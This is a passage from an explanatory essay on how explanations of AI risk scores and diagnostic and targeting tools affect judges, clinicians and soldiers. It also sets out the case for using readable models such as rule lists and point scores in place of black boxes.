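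Much of this apparent algorithm aversion was a disagreement about the purpose of a sentence. Young people score high because youth is one of the best predictors of crime, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young offenders less to blame. After Virginia adopted the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

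A judge who departs from a score for this reason may have judged its accuracy correctly, but needs to know how much age counted in the score. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the scores had most influence, partly because judges used their discretion more leniently for white defendants with high scores than for black defendants with the same scores.

How officials present a score also matters. In Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, judges made different bail decisions when the recommendation attached to a score changed, even though the score stayed the same. In Dane County, Wisconsin, by contrast, researchers randomly decided whether a judge saw a defendant's Public Safety Assessment, and seeing it had little overall effect on decisions.

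Unlike those studies, a small one did test explanations. It asked eight sitting American state judges to think aloud as they considered pretrial risk scores with counterfactual explanations. The explanations did not change the judges' decisions. At first the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for real facts about the defendant. Once they understood, they disregarded them because they had to decide about the actual defendant. Eight judges are too few to settle much, but their reaction makes sense, since a counterfactual is less useful to a judge who accepts the record than to someone disputing it.

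### Tools that lawyers and judges ignored

Explanations can't influence people who never look at the tool. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) draws on interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, which had recently introduced a risk score for sentencing. Judges overwhelmingly ignored the score and called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". The study attributes this less to distrust of algorithms than to organisational causes, such as county customs about presentence reports and changes that the state's sentencing commission had made to the tool after years of opposition. Explaining better how the score worked would not have addressed these causes.

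Defence lawyers can be just as hard to interest. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, gave public defenders software that predicted a client's likely sentence, which could help them advise the client on a plea offer. The lawyers had said they were keen, and a quiz showed that the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing.

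Interviews suggested several reasons. The lawyers were used to working in a certain way and doubted that the software would be worth the trouble, and its design raised ethical questions that reduced their trust. Some also distrusted it because it lacked information that they had. This last objection is reasonable, but a lawyer who knows that the judge dislikes a particular prosecutor may still predict worse than a program trained on thousands of criminal sentences. Listing the software's inputs would confirm the lawyer's suspicion that something was missing, but would not show how little the missing fact usually mattered. Comparing the lawyer's past predictions with the software's would be more persuasive, and would also show when the lawyer's extra knowledge did help.

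Abrams and colleagues' result is a strong example of algorithm aversion in one respect, because they had measured both the software and the lawyers. It is weaker in another, because predicting a sentence well is only part of getting a client a better one, and nobody knows whether the software would have led to better sentences.

### Explaining a ruling to the person who lost

Explanations can have a large effect on the people a court rules against. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes an experiment in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had used AI to help reach a decision against them. Some participants read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and the rest got no explanation.

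On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read about their own case. Feeling respected by the court seems to have been the biggest reason, and it accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

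Respect matters, and a court that explains itself may deserve more trust. But the experiment measured only acceptance, because participants could not check whether the ruling was right. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly, and explanations reduce the share who appeal from 50% to 40% among both the rightly and the wrongly decided cases. Ten fewer wrong rulings would then reach an appeal court. A useful explanation would discourage appeals among the 900 and encourage them among the 100, who could then recognise a false entry or a factor that shouldn't have counted. An experiment could test this by giving some participants a ruling with a visible mistake.

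Until someone runs that test, courts should be wary of adopting explanations just because they reduce appeals, since a convincing explanation that misrepresents the model might reduce them just as much.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Medicine has better evidence because researchers can use old cases with known diagnoses. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient could have more than one. For each case, the clinicians saw the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray.

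In some cases a model also gave its estimate for each disease. This was either a standard model or one the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the X-ray (a saliency map).

| Help given | Change in clinicians' accuracy from 73.0% with no AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
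| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model raised it. Heat maps reduced that loss by only 2.3 points, a difference small enough to be chance. The plausible range for their effect was from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, and even a 7.2-point improvement would leave clinicians well below their accuracy without AI. Two thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that such models could be systematically biased.

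The clinicians assessed invented patients online and might have looked more carefully at real ones. The biased model was also much worse than a hospital would knowingly buy. But hospitals bought the Epic sepsis model without knowing how poorly it performed, and the experiment tested the situation in which people most need an explanation. The small gain from adding heat maps to the standard model is weaker evidence for heat maps, since they could have produced it merely by persuading clinicians to trust the model.

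In another experiment, Senoner and colleagues asked radiologists to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays (*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, 2024). Some saw only an AI's score, while others also saw a heat map. Those with the heat map had a balanced accuracy 4.7 percentage points higher.

The results may reflect how easily clinicians can check the highlighted evidence in each task. A radiologist who sees a highlighted spot can look at it and decide whether it is a lesion, so the map makes the AI's answer easier to check. A clinician cannot tell from any single spot on an X-ray whether breathlessness comes from pneumonia or heart failure, so highlighted lungs give them little to check. If this is right, an explanation's value depends on whether it points to evidence that the user can judge independently, which a heat map can do for some diagnoses but not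 others.

Explanations can also make doctors more confident in their decisions without improving those decisions. Chanda and colleagues (2024) gave 116 dermatologists an AI that explained its melanoma diagnoses by naming the features dermatologists look for and marking them on the image. Compared with the same kind of AI without explanations, it increased the dermatologists' trust in the AI and confidence in their own diagnoses, but not their accuracy. A hospital that only surveyed its dermatologists could therefore wrongly conclude that the explanations had improved their diagnoses.

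### Recent trials with doctors

Language models always give reasons when asked, and doctors can find those reasons convincing even when the answer is wrong. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. Those physicians scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%.

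The trial was small, and current models make fewer mistakes than the one it used. Doctors therefore get bad advice less often, but they may find each mistake harder to catch. A review of earlier experiments, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when a machine was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A doctor who has seen a system like MAI-DxO get 50 cases right in a row has little reason to read its reasoning closely on the next one.

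In the largest recent trial with real patients, Hernström and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden either to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. The false positive rate was nearly the same (1.5% compared with 1.4%), and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. In follow-up results from 2026, the AI group had 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women that appeared between screenings and may have been missed at screening, compared with 1.76 in the standard group.

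This is the kind of evidence London wants for medical AI, and it is much stronger than any experiment with written cases. It supports the combination of scores, marks and changed workload, so it can't show how much the marks contributed. To find that out, a trial would have to give every radiologist the same scores and randomly hide the marks from some.

### Israeli personnel and simulated strikes

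Armed forces now use decision-support systems that sift intelligence and suggest targets. Press reports claimed that Israeli operators in Gaza approved suggestions from one such system, Lavender, in as little as 20 seconds, and many lawyers and ethicists saw this as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such fast decisions were probably wrong. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) complains that scholars have repeated the assumption of automation bias until it sounds like established fact, with little evidence from people who make such decisions.

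Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler therefore built a replica of a real targeting system. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants making simulated decisions assessed intelligence that either AI or human analysts had provided about a target.

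The team found no automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when human intelligence officers had supplied the information, especially when the strike would cause great harm to civilians and their property.

Accounts of how explanations affected this gap differ slightly. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, says explainable features reduced the aversion. Shereshevsky's essay, published two months before the paper, says more detailed information "eliminated the gap". Both can describe a gap that became too small to detect, so "reduced" is the safer word. Suppose each experiment had about 1,000 participants, split evenly between AI and human analysts, and each person made one yes-or-no decision. If about half approved, chance alone could produce a difference of up to six percentage points, so a real gap of three or four points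 could easily go unnoticed.

It is also unclear how much of the reduction came from the explanation. A commenter on Schneier's post, citing the paper's figures, says that the explanatory material, three pieces of source data for each strike, appeared only in the second experiment. If so, the comparison is between two experiments that may have differed in other ways, which is weaker evidence than randomly showing the source data to only some participants.

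Neither wording shows that decisions improved. The gap measures how differently participants treated AI and human analysts, but not which strikes were justified. If the intelligence from both sources was equally good, participants may have trusted the AI too little or the human officers too much. If they trusted the officers too much, an explanation that raised approval of the AI's targets would have extended that mistake to the AI. The abstract also reports more thoughtful evaluations of the AI's recommendations, which is encouraging, though an officer who evaluates a recommendation carefully can still approve the wrong target.

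To test whether the explanation improves officers' decisions, the researchers would need to set in advance which targets were valid. Some could be invalid for a reason visible in the source data, such as an address the suspect had moved out of a month earlier. The explanation would have worked if officers with the source data rejected more of these than officers without it, and approved as many of the valid targets.

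### West Point cadets and aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, on a task with right answers. The cadets had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet identified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an identification, and the cadet could change the first answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in nine countries in 2022.

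| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to it, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted for age, practice score and other differences) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting the AI's correct answer, as a share of all rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

These figures cover only the easier rounds, in which people could see all the features they needed. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. They were also much better at the task, but a difference remained after adjusting for practice scores. Their training may partly explain it, but so may the three years between the surveys, when language models became familiar to almost everyone.

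The figure for algorithm aversion in the last row is probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues conclude from that row that aversion was far more common than automation bias, but they counted people as following advice only if they switched answers. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of them, the 702 members of the public would have had about 1,560 rounds with advice, and the reported count was 1,592. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI merely agreed with the first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would have counted as rejecting correct advice.

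Another difficulty is that the experiment made correct and incorrect advice equally likely, and with only two possible answers, advice that is right half the time contains no information. Participants could not have known this, since some of the advice came with an assurance that the AI or analyst had been extensively tested. Cadets switched nearly twice as often with that assurance as when they heard that testing was still under way. The assurance was unrelated to accuracy in the experiment, though relying on it would be sensible elsewhere.

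None of the participants received a reason for the identification, so the study shows how people respond to advice, and to a claim that someone has tested it, but not how they respond to explanations. Explanations would be easy to add. For example, the AI could point to the tapered wing that supported its answer, and the participant could look at it again.

### Time, training and feedback

| | Courts | Medicine | Armed forces |
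|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Often minutes for bail, longer for sentencing | Minutes for an alert, sometimes days for a diagnosis | Seconds in air defence, minutes to hours for a planned strike |
| Training | Law, usually with little statistics | Diagnostic tests and their errors, but seldom the particular model | Drills with equipment, and at West Point some teaching about AI |
| Feedback on errors | New arrests of people released, and almost nothing about people detained | Often within days, though treatment can hide the answer | Immediate in exercises, slow and incomplete in war |

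How useful an explanation is depends partly on how much time the reader has. Kahn and colleagues report that American commanders in the war against Iran received in minutes targeting information that used to take hours or days. Shereshevsky imagines an AI that produces 50 targets a day where human analysts once found 100 a year. An officer who reviewed all 50 in a ten-hour shift would have 12 minutes for each, perhaps only enough to check three pieces of source data. A sentencing judge has time for a longer explanation, but the Pennsylvania interviews suggest that having the time doesn't mean a judge will read it.

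Training helps people resist wrong AI advice, but not reliably. The cadets resisted it fairly well, whereas the physicians in Pakistan still followed a good deal of it after 20 hours of instruction. The cadets could check the AI's answer against three visible features, while a subtly wrong diagnosis may look the same as a correct one. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found that the best protection against automation bias is a design that makes people verify advice themselves, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

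Judges, doctors and soldiers differ most in the feedback they get on their decisions. Judges hear about defendants they released who are arrested again, but never find out how many of those they detained would have stayed out of trouble, so wrongly high scores go undetected. In Stevenson and Doleac's interviews, many judges said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than detaining someone who would not have. A low score might protect a judge from blame, and Stevenson and Doleac suggest this as one reason why Virginia's sex offenders got shorter sentences on average after the tool arrived, although it had authorised only longer ones. A judge who used a score this way would have little interest in whether its explanation was faithful.

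Doctors can learn more from their mistakes. A radiologist who accepts a highlighted spot as cancer can later read the biopsy result and gradually learn when the highlights are misleading. This only works if the hospital sends the result back to the person who made the decision, along with the original advice and explanation. There is also no result to send for patients who were never tested or treated.

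After a real strike, an officer may never learn who was inside the building. Exercises are therefore the best place for soldiers to find out how they misplace their trust. An instructor can plant false targets among valid ones, show the explanation to only some trainees, and then tell each trainee which errors they accepted. Too many false targets may teach officers to reject a system they should usually believe, for example if half its advice is wrong in training but only one piece in a hundred is wrong in the field.

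## Using models that people can read

A judge or doctor who receives a post-hoc explanation has two things to check, the black box and the explanation. Rudin thinks that high-stakes decisions should involve only one, a model that people can read. Her argument has three steps:

1. A post-hoc explanation can't match the black box everywhere. If it did, it could do the black box's job, and nobody would need the black box.
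2. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure, a readable model is often just as accurate.
3. People who make high-stakes decisions should therefore use the readable model.

The first step holds for a simple stand-in that imitates the whole model, but some explanations of single cases are exactly right. A counterfactual can be true even though it leaves out the rest of the formula, and Glenn Rodríguez needed only one to show what the wrong answer on his COMPAS form had done to his score. The flaws of explanations therefore don't settle whether to use a black box, and a lot depends on the second step. There is little reason to accept a black box if a readable model is as accurate, but if the readable model is less accurate, someone has to decide how much accuracy is worth giving up.

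Rudin adds that a readable model helps people combine its score with facts the model leaves out. For example, COMPAS scores don't depend on how serious the current charge is, and she suspects many judges don't know this.

### A rule list for rearrest

CORELS is a program that finds short lists of if-then rules. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, ran it on ProPublica's records of 6,907 defendants in Broward County. It looks for the list $d$ with the lowest value of

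$$R(d)=\frac{\text{number of people misclassified}}{\text{number of people}}+\lambda K$$

where $K$ is the number of rules and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each. With $\lambda=0.005$, an extra rule has to correct the predictions for at least 0.5% of the people in the training data, or about 31 of 6,217.

The program had about 122 conditions to choose from, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male", which allow more than 200 million lists of four rules. It avoids checking them all by discarding beginnings that can't lead to a better list. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 34% of people, so $R=0.34+0.015=0.355$. Another list starts with two rules that already misclassify 35% of people. Later rules apply only to people who didn't match the earlier rules, so they can't correct those mistakes. Every list with that beginning has an $R$ of at least $0.35+0.01=0.36$, so the program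 can drop them all. When no beginnings are left to check, the program has proved that no list made from these conditions has a lower $R$ on the training data than the best one found. On the Broward data this took less than a minute.

One of the resulting lists is:

| Rule | Defendant | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man aged 18 to 20 | Arrest within two years |
| 2 | Otherwise, aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
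| 3 | Otherwise, more than three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
| 4 | Everyone else | No arrest |

Rule 1 doesn't apply to a 22-year-old man with two prior offences, because he is over 20, but rule 2 does, so the list predicts an arrest. He can see that it would have predicted no arrest if he had only one prior offence or were 24. If one of the two offences belongs to someone else, he can work out the corrected prediction himself.

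He can also see what is questionable about the list, which predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences. A defence lawyer could quickly challenge that, whereas Eric Loomis could only object in general terms that COMPAS took his sex into account.

In ten rounds of testing on people left out of the training data, lists like this one were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time when a score of 5 or more was counted as a prediction of arrest. Eight other algorithms, including random forests, did about equally well. None was very accurate, since predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right about 54% of the time.

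### A point score for seizures

Some critically ill patients have seizures that cause no visible movement and show up only on an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Hospitals can't monitor everyone for days, so they need to know who is at risk. *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (Struck, Ustun and colleagues, 2017) presents a score called 2HELPS2B for estimating this risk.

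They used RiskSLIM, a program that chooses points for each feature by solving

$$\min_{b}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\sum_j b_jx_{ij}}\right)+\lambda\times(\text{number of non-zero } b_j)$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is feature $j$ of patient $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the patient had a seizure and −1 if not. The first part penalises wrong predictions, especially confident ones, and the second penalises each feature used. The points $b_j$ must be small whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder for a computer to solve but lets a doctor add them up mentally. Rudin warns that rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression instead tends to give a less accurate score.

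| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A rhythmic or repeating EEG pattern faster than two cycles a second | 1 |
| Isolated epileptic spikes | 1 |
| Repeating or rhythmic patterns on one side of the brain, or independently on both | 1 |
| Extra features superimposed on such a pattern | 1 |
| A previous seizure | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |

QxMD's *2HELPS2B Score*, an online calculator, gives the risk of a seizure within 72 hours as 5% for a total score of 0; 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% for scores of 1 to 5; and over 95% for 6 or 7. These figures follow the formula $1/(1+e^{3-s})$, where $s$ is the total score.

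A hypothetical patient is confused after a brain haemorrhage. She had a seizure yesterday (1 point), and her EEG shows isolated spikes (1 point) but none of the other patterns. Her total is 2, so her risk is 27%, and the calculator recommends 24 hours of monitoring. A neurologist who decides that the "spikes" are interference from the ventilator can subtract that point and immediately see that the total drops to 1, the risk to 12% and the recommended monitoring to 12 hours.

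The 2HELPS2B score had an AUC of 0.819 on 5,427 recordings from 4,772 patients, and its predicted risks differed from the observed rates by an average of 2.7 percentage points, according to Medical Xpress' *2HELPS2B model identifies seizure risk in critically ill* (2017). It isn't meant for patients who have had a cardiac arrest. Readers can easily follow how the score is added up, but five of its six inputs depend on an expert recognising patterns in an EEG, and that judgement isn't easy to follow.

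### Whether readable models are less accurate

The best-known evidence against complicated risk scores comes from Dressel and Farid (2018). *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* compared COMPAS's predictions for 1,000 Broward defendants with those of people recruited online, who saw short descriptions of the defendants. These people's pooled answers were right 67% of the time, about as often as COMPAS, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that a logistic regression with seven features was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. A version with only age and the number of previous convictions did almost exactly as well as COMPAS.

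This is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS, but it doesn't show that two features are enough to predict crime. The Broward data contain few other useful facts, and the share of correct yes-or-no answers is a crude measure. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment with similar results, then tried other data. When they gave a logistic regression ten more facts about each offender, such as employment and drug use, it gave hardly any more correct answers but was better at ranking offenders by risk. In one state, the half of offenders whom the model rated riskiest included 80% of those who later returned to prison, compared with 58% for the half whom the online participants rated riskiest.

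The extra facts improved prediction without making the model a black box, because a logistic regression with 15 features still fits on one page. For Rudin's second step, the relevant comparison is between readable models and the best black boxes. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* compared them on six kinds of crime over two time periods, using 1,956 records from Broward and about 250,000 from Kentucky. In Kentucky, the AUC of the best readable model was within 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points of the best black box's. A one-point difference means the better model correctly ranks one more pair of people in every hundred.

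The readable models that came closest to the black boxes in accuracy were additive models, in which a reader looks up each feature on its own graph. One version for Kentucky had 28 steps based on 14 features. A three-row points table from RiskSLIM was less accurate in Kentucky, and on one task it did slightly worse than the Public Safety Assessment. A court that wants a score defendants can add up themselves may therefore have to give up a little more accuracy.

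Using a model from another place reduced accuracy far more. Readable models trained on Broward data lost between 4.6 and 12 points of AUC when the researchers used them to predict rearrest in Kentucky, and the black boxes lost between 5.1 and 8.6. A county that buys a sophisticated model fitted elsewhere could easily get less accurate predictions than one that fits a simple model to its own records.

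### The newest competitors

The black boxes in the Kentucky study included boosted trees, long the standard for data in tables. Since then, researchers have developed neural networks that are trained on huge numbers of artificial tables. The best known, TabPFN, takes a table of past cases along with a new case and predicts the new case's outcome, so the user doesn't have to train a model.

These networks often beat boosted trees by a few points. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared the two on 49 datasets, and TabPFN scored 0.854 on average, while boosted trees scored 0.828. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical gain in accuracy at two to four percentage points. But *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports AUCs on medical data that look quite different:

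| Data | Boosted trees (XGBoost) | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.885 | 0.901 |
| Diabetes | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| Seriously ill hospital patients (SUPPORT2) | 0.981 | 0.979 |
| Intensive care (MIMIC) | 0.819 | 0.792 |
| Intensive care (eICU) | 0.792 | 0.759 |

TabPFN-3's lead on heart disease and diabetes is smaller than the variation between test runs, and it is clearly behind on both sets of intensive care records. One of the 24 blocks in its network did nearly as well as the whole network on most of the data. Much of the network's complexity therefore seems unnecessary for these tasks.

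These studies compare one black box with another, so they give only a rough idea of how much accuracy a scorecard would lose. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) tested a compromise, changing the last step of such networks so that every prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. On 55 datasets, the changed networks did about as well as the originals. A doctor could see which earlier patients a 30% risk came from and look up their records. But the network still determines which patients count as similar, and the doctor can't see how. A defendant would have even more reason to object to such a score, because it is openly an average of what other people did.

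Whether readable models are as accurate as black boxes is therefore less settled than it was in 2019. On court records, readable models seem to lose little accuracy. On some other tables, the newest networks may be several points better, and in a hospital that could mean missed diagnoses. Rudin replies that reading a model can also improve it. When she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other. Engineers who could read the models noticed errors in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. A comparison on a fixed dataset leaves out this benefit, as well as the experts' time, which Rudin admits can be considerable.

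### Why a simple model often exists

It may seem a lucky coincidence that simple models do so well. Rudin and her colleagues argue that it is to be expected whenever many different models are about equally accurate. They call these models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. In symbols, it is

$$\{f\in\mathcal F:\ L(f)\le L(f^*)+\theta\}$$

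where $\mathcal F$ contains all the models under consideration, $L$ measures a model's error on the data, $f^*$ is the model with the least error, and $\theta$ is the extra error that people are willing to accept. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) works out conditions under which a large set of this kind must contain a simple model.

The more models there are that predict about as well as the best one, the better the chance that one of them is simple. Suppose the most accurate bail score gives youth a weight of 0.83 and prior arrests a weight of 1.12. If any weights within 0.2 of these do about as well, then so does a score that gives one point for each, which anyone can add up. That simpler score would not do as well if accuracy dropped as soon as a weight moved by 0.05.

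In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain why the set of models that do about equally well is often large for data from courts and hospitals. Outcomes there are partly random. If 100 defendants have identical records and 60 are rearrested, every model will be wrong about at least 40 of them. A complex model fitted to such data tends to learn chance patterns that don't recur, so analysts who test their models on new cases end up choosing from simpler ones. A larger share of these simpler models do about equally well.

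Under this argument, a simple model is likely but not guaranteed, and the argument has little bearing on problems without much randomness. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the example of a photograph of a chair, which always shows a chair. Complex networks perform much better than simple models on images and language, where models can keep improving towards perfect accuracy.

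Having many good models is also worse for the person being scored than for the analyst, because the choice of model can change that person's prediction. Another CORELS list for Broward is the same as the one above except that its second rule stops at age 22. A 23-year-old with two prior offences is predicted to be arrested under one list but not the other. This is predictive multiplicity again. Publishing the list doesn't remove it, but does let the 23-year-old find out that the prediction depends on which list is used.

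### Images, text and battles

CORELS and RiskSLIM need features that already mean something to people. Individual pixels don't, so a short list of rules about them would be useless. Rudin describes neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, the network might match its head and throat to those of known sparrows, then add up the similarities. Because the network uses these comparisons to calculate its answer, they are a faithful explanation of it. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from.

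Such a network might have exposed some of the shortcuts in chest X-rays. If it had matched a patient's image to the metal marker in an old one, a radiologist would have noticed. However, the network learns its own measure of similarity, so it could still match two patches of lung because of a faint trace of the scanner. A radiologist who saw the two patches would not know why the network had matched them.

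A black box can also produce the features that a readable model uses. A language model could read a doctor's notes and record whether the patient has chest pain, and a points table could use such entries to suggest a diagnosis. The doctor can then check each entry against the notes, which is easier than checking a diagnosis. This only works if the chosen entries can capture the important information.

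Nobody can test Rudin's second step on simulated battles, because there is usually no real outcome to compare them with. A readable rule for the enemy's behaviour may be easier to discuss than a trained agent, but no AUC can show that the rule is as good.

### Bad targets and biased records

A readable model can be accurate by the usual measures and still be unfair. The CORELS lists for Broward do not use race, and the program left it out even when Angelino and colleagues made it available. Yet the lists wrongly flag black defendants much more often than white ones, as COMPAS does, partly because black defendants in the data have more recorded crimes (an average of 4.4, compared with 2.6 for white defendants). If some of those records reflect heavier policing, a rule about "more than three prior offences" repeats that bias.

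Angelino and colleagues also used New York police records to predict whether a frisked person would have a weapon. One list predicted a weapon if the officer had reported a suspicious object or if the stop was on transit property, and no weapon otherwise. The list is easy to understand, but the data cover only people whom officers chose to frisk. The data can't show how many weapons officers would have found on people they didn't frisk, and whether an object is "suspicious" is the officer's opinion.

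A readable model makes such problems easier to raise. If the care-management score had been a card with the line "high medical spending last year: 3 points", a nurse might have asked what spending had to do with being ill. But the nurse would still have needed the comparison of Black and white patients to learn how much harm the score did.

People can also make mistakes with readable scores, though the defence can redo the calculation. Angelino and colleagues mention that officials have miscalculated even the nine-factor Public Safety Assessment in serious criminal cases, which led to a lawsuit.

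### Who would pay for a model anyone can copy

A company that charges for each prediction can't easily sell three rules that fit on an index card. Rudin considers this the main obstacle to using interpretable models and thinks only policy can overcome it. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

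The stronger rule doesn't go as far as the right to a glass box that she and Brandon Garrett later proposed for criminal cases, since it allows a black box that is more accurate. It would also leave room for argument over what counts as equal, such as whether an AUC half a point lower is close enough. The weaker rule is easier to adopt but also easier to get around, because a company could compare its product with a poor readable model. Decision trees built with a method from 1984 did worst on nearly every test in Broward, so a vendor who used only those for comparison would make readable models look less accurate than they can be. A regulator could prevent this by naming the methods to try, or by giving outside researchers the data.

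Another argument for secrecy is that people might manipulate a score they understand. This is a fair worry for a questionnaire about attitudes, but it matters less for a score based on age and convictions, which a defendant can't change before a bail hearing.

Public money or charity can replace licence fees. A foundation funded the Public Safety Assessment, and university doctors and computer scientists created the seizure score 2HELPS2B. Since anyone may use 2HELPS2B, other hospitals can test it on their own patients, as Struck and colleagues (2020) did at independent centres. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the resulting model.

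### Where a switch is practical now

Courts could now replace secret risk scores for bail, sentencing and parole with models that people can read. The features are already in tables, the loss of accuracy is small, and courts already use one published score, the Public Safety Assessment. Each jurisdiction would need to fit the model to its own records, or at least test it on them. This argument doesn't extend to face recognition or DNA software.

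Hospitals can switch to readable models for some tasks, such as estimating the risk of death from pneumonia or of a seizure. It is less clear whether they can do so for sepsis. Epic's second sepsis model is harder to read than its first and does much better, but the switch to boosted trees was only one of several changes and may have contributed little to the improvement. A hospital could find out by fitting an additive model to the same records, with the same definition of sepsis, and comparing its accuracy with that of Epic's second model. No readable substitute is ready for X-rays and mammograms.

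Armed forces can't yet expect a readable model to perform as well as a trained combat agent or language model. But they can limit what the black box does, as the Brazilian team did when it kept written rules for everything except engaging the enemy. In a war game, an umpire's rulebook can similarly limit the black box's role in adjudication, and players can read the rulebook before the game starts.
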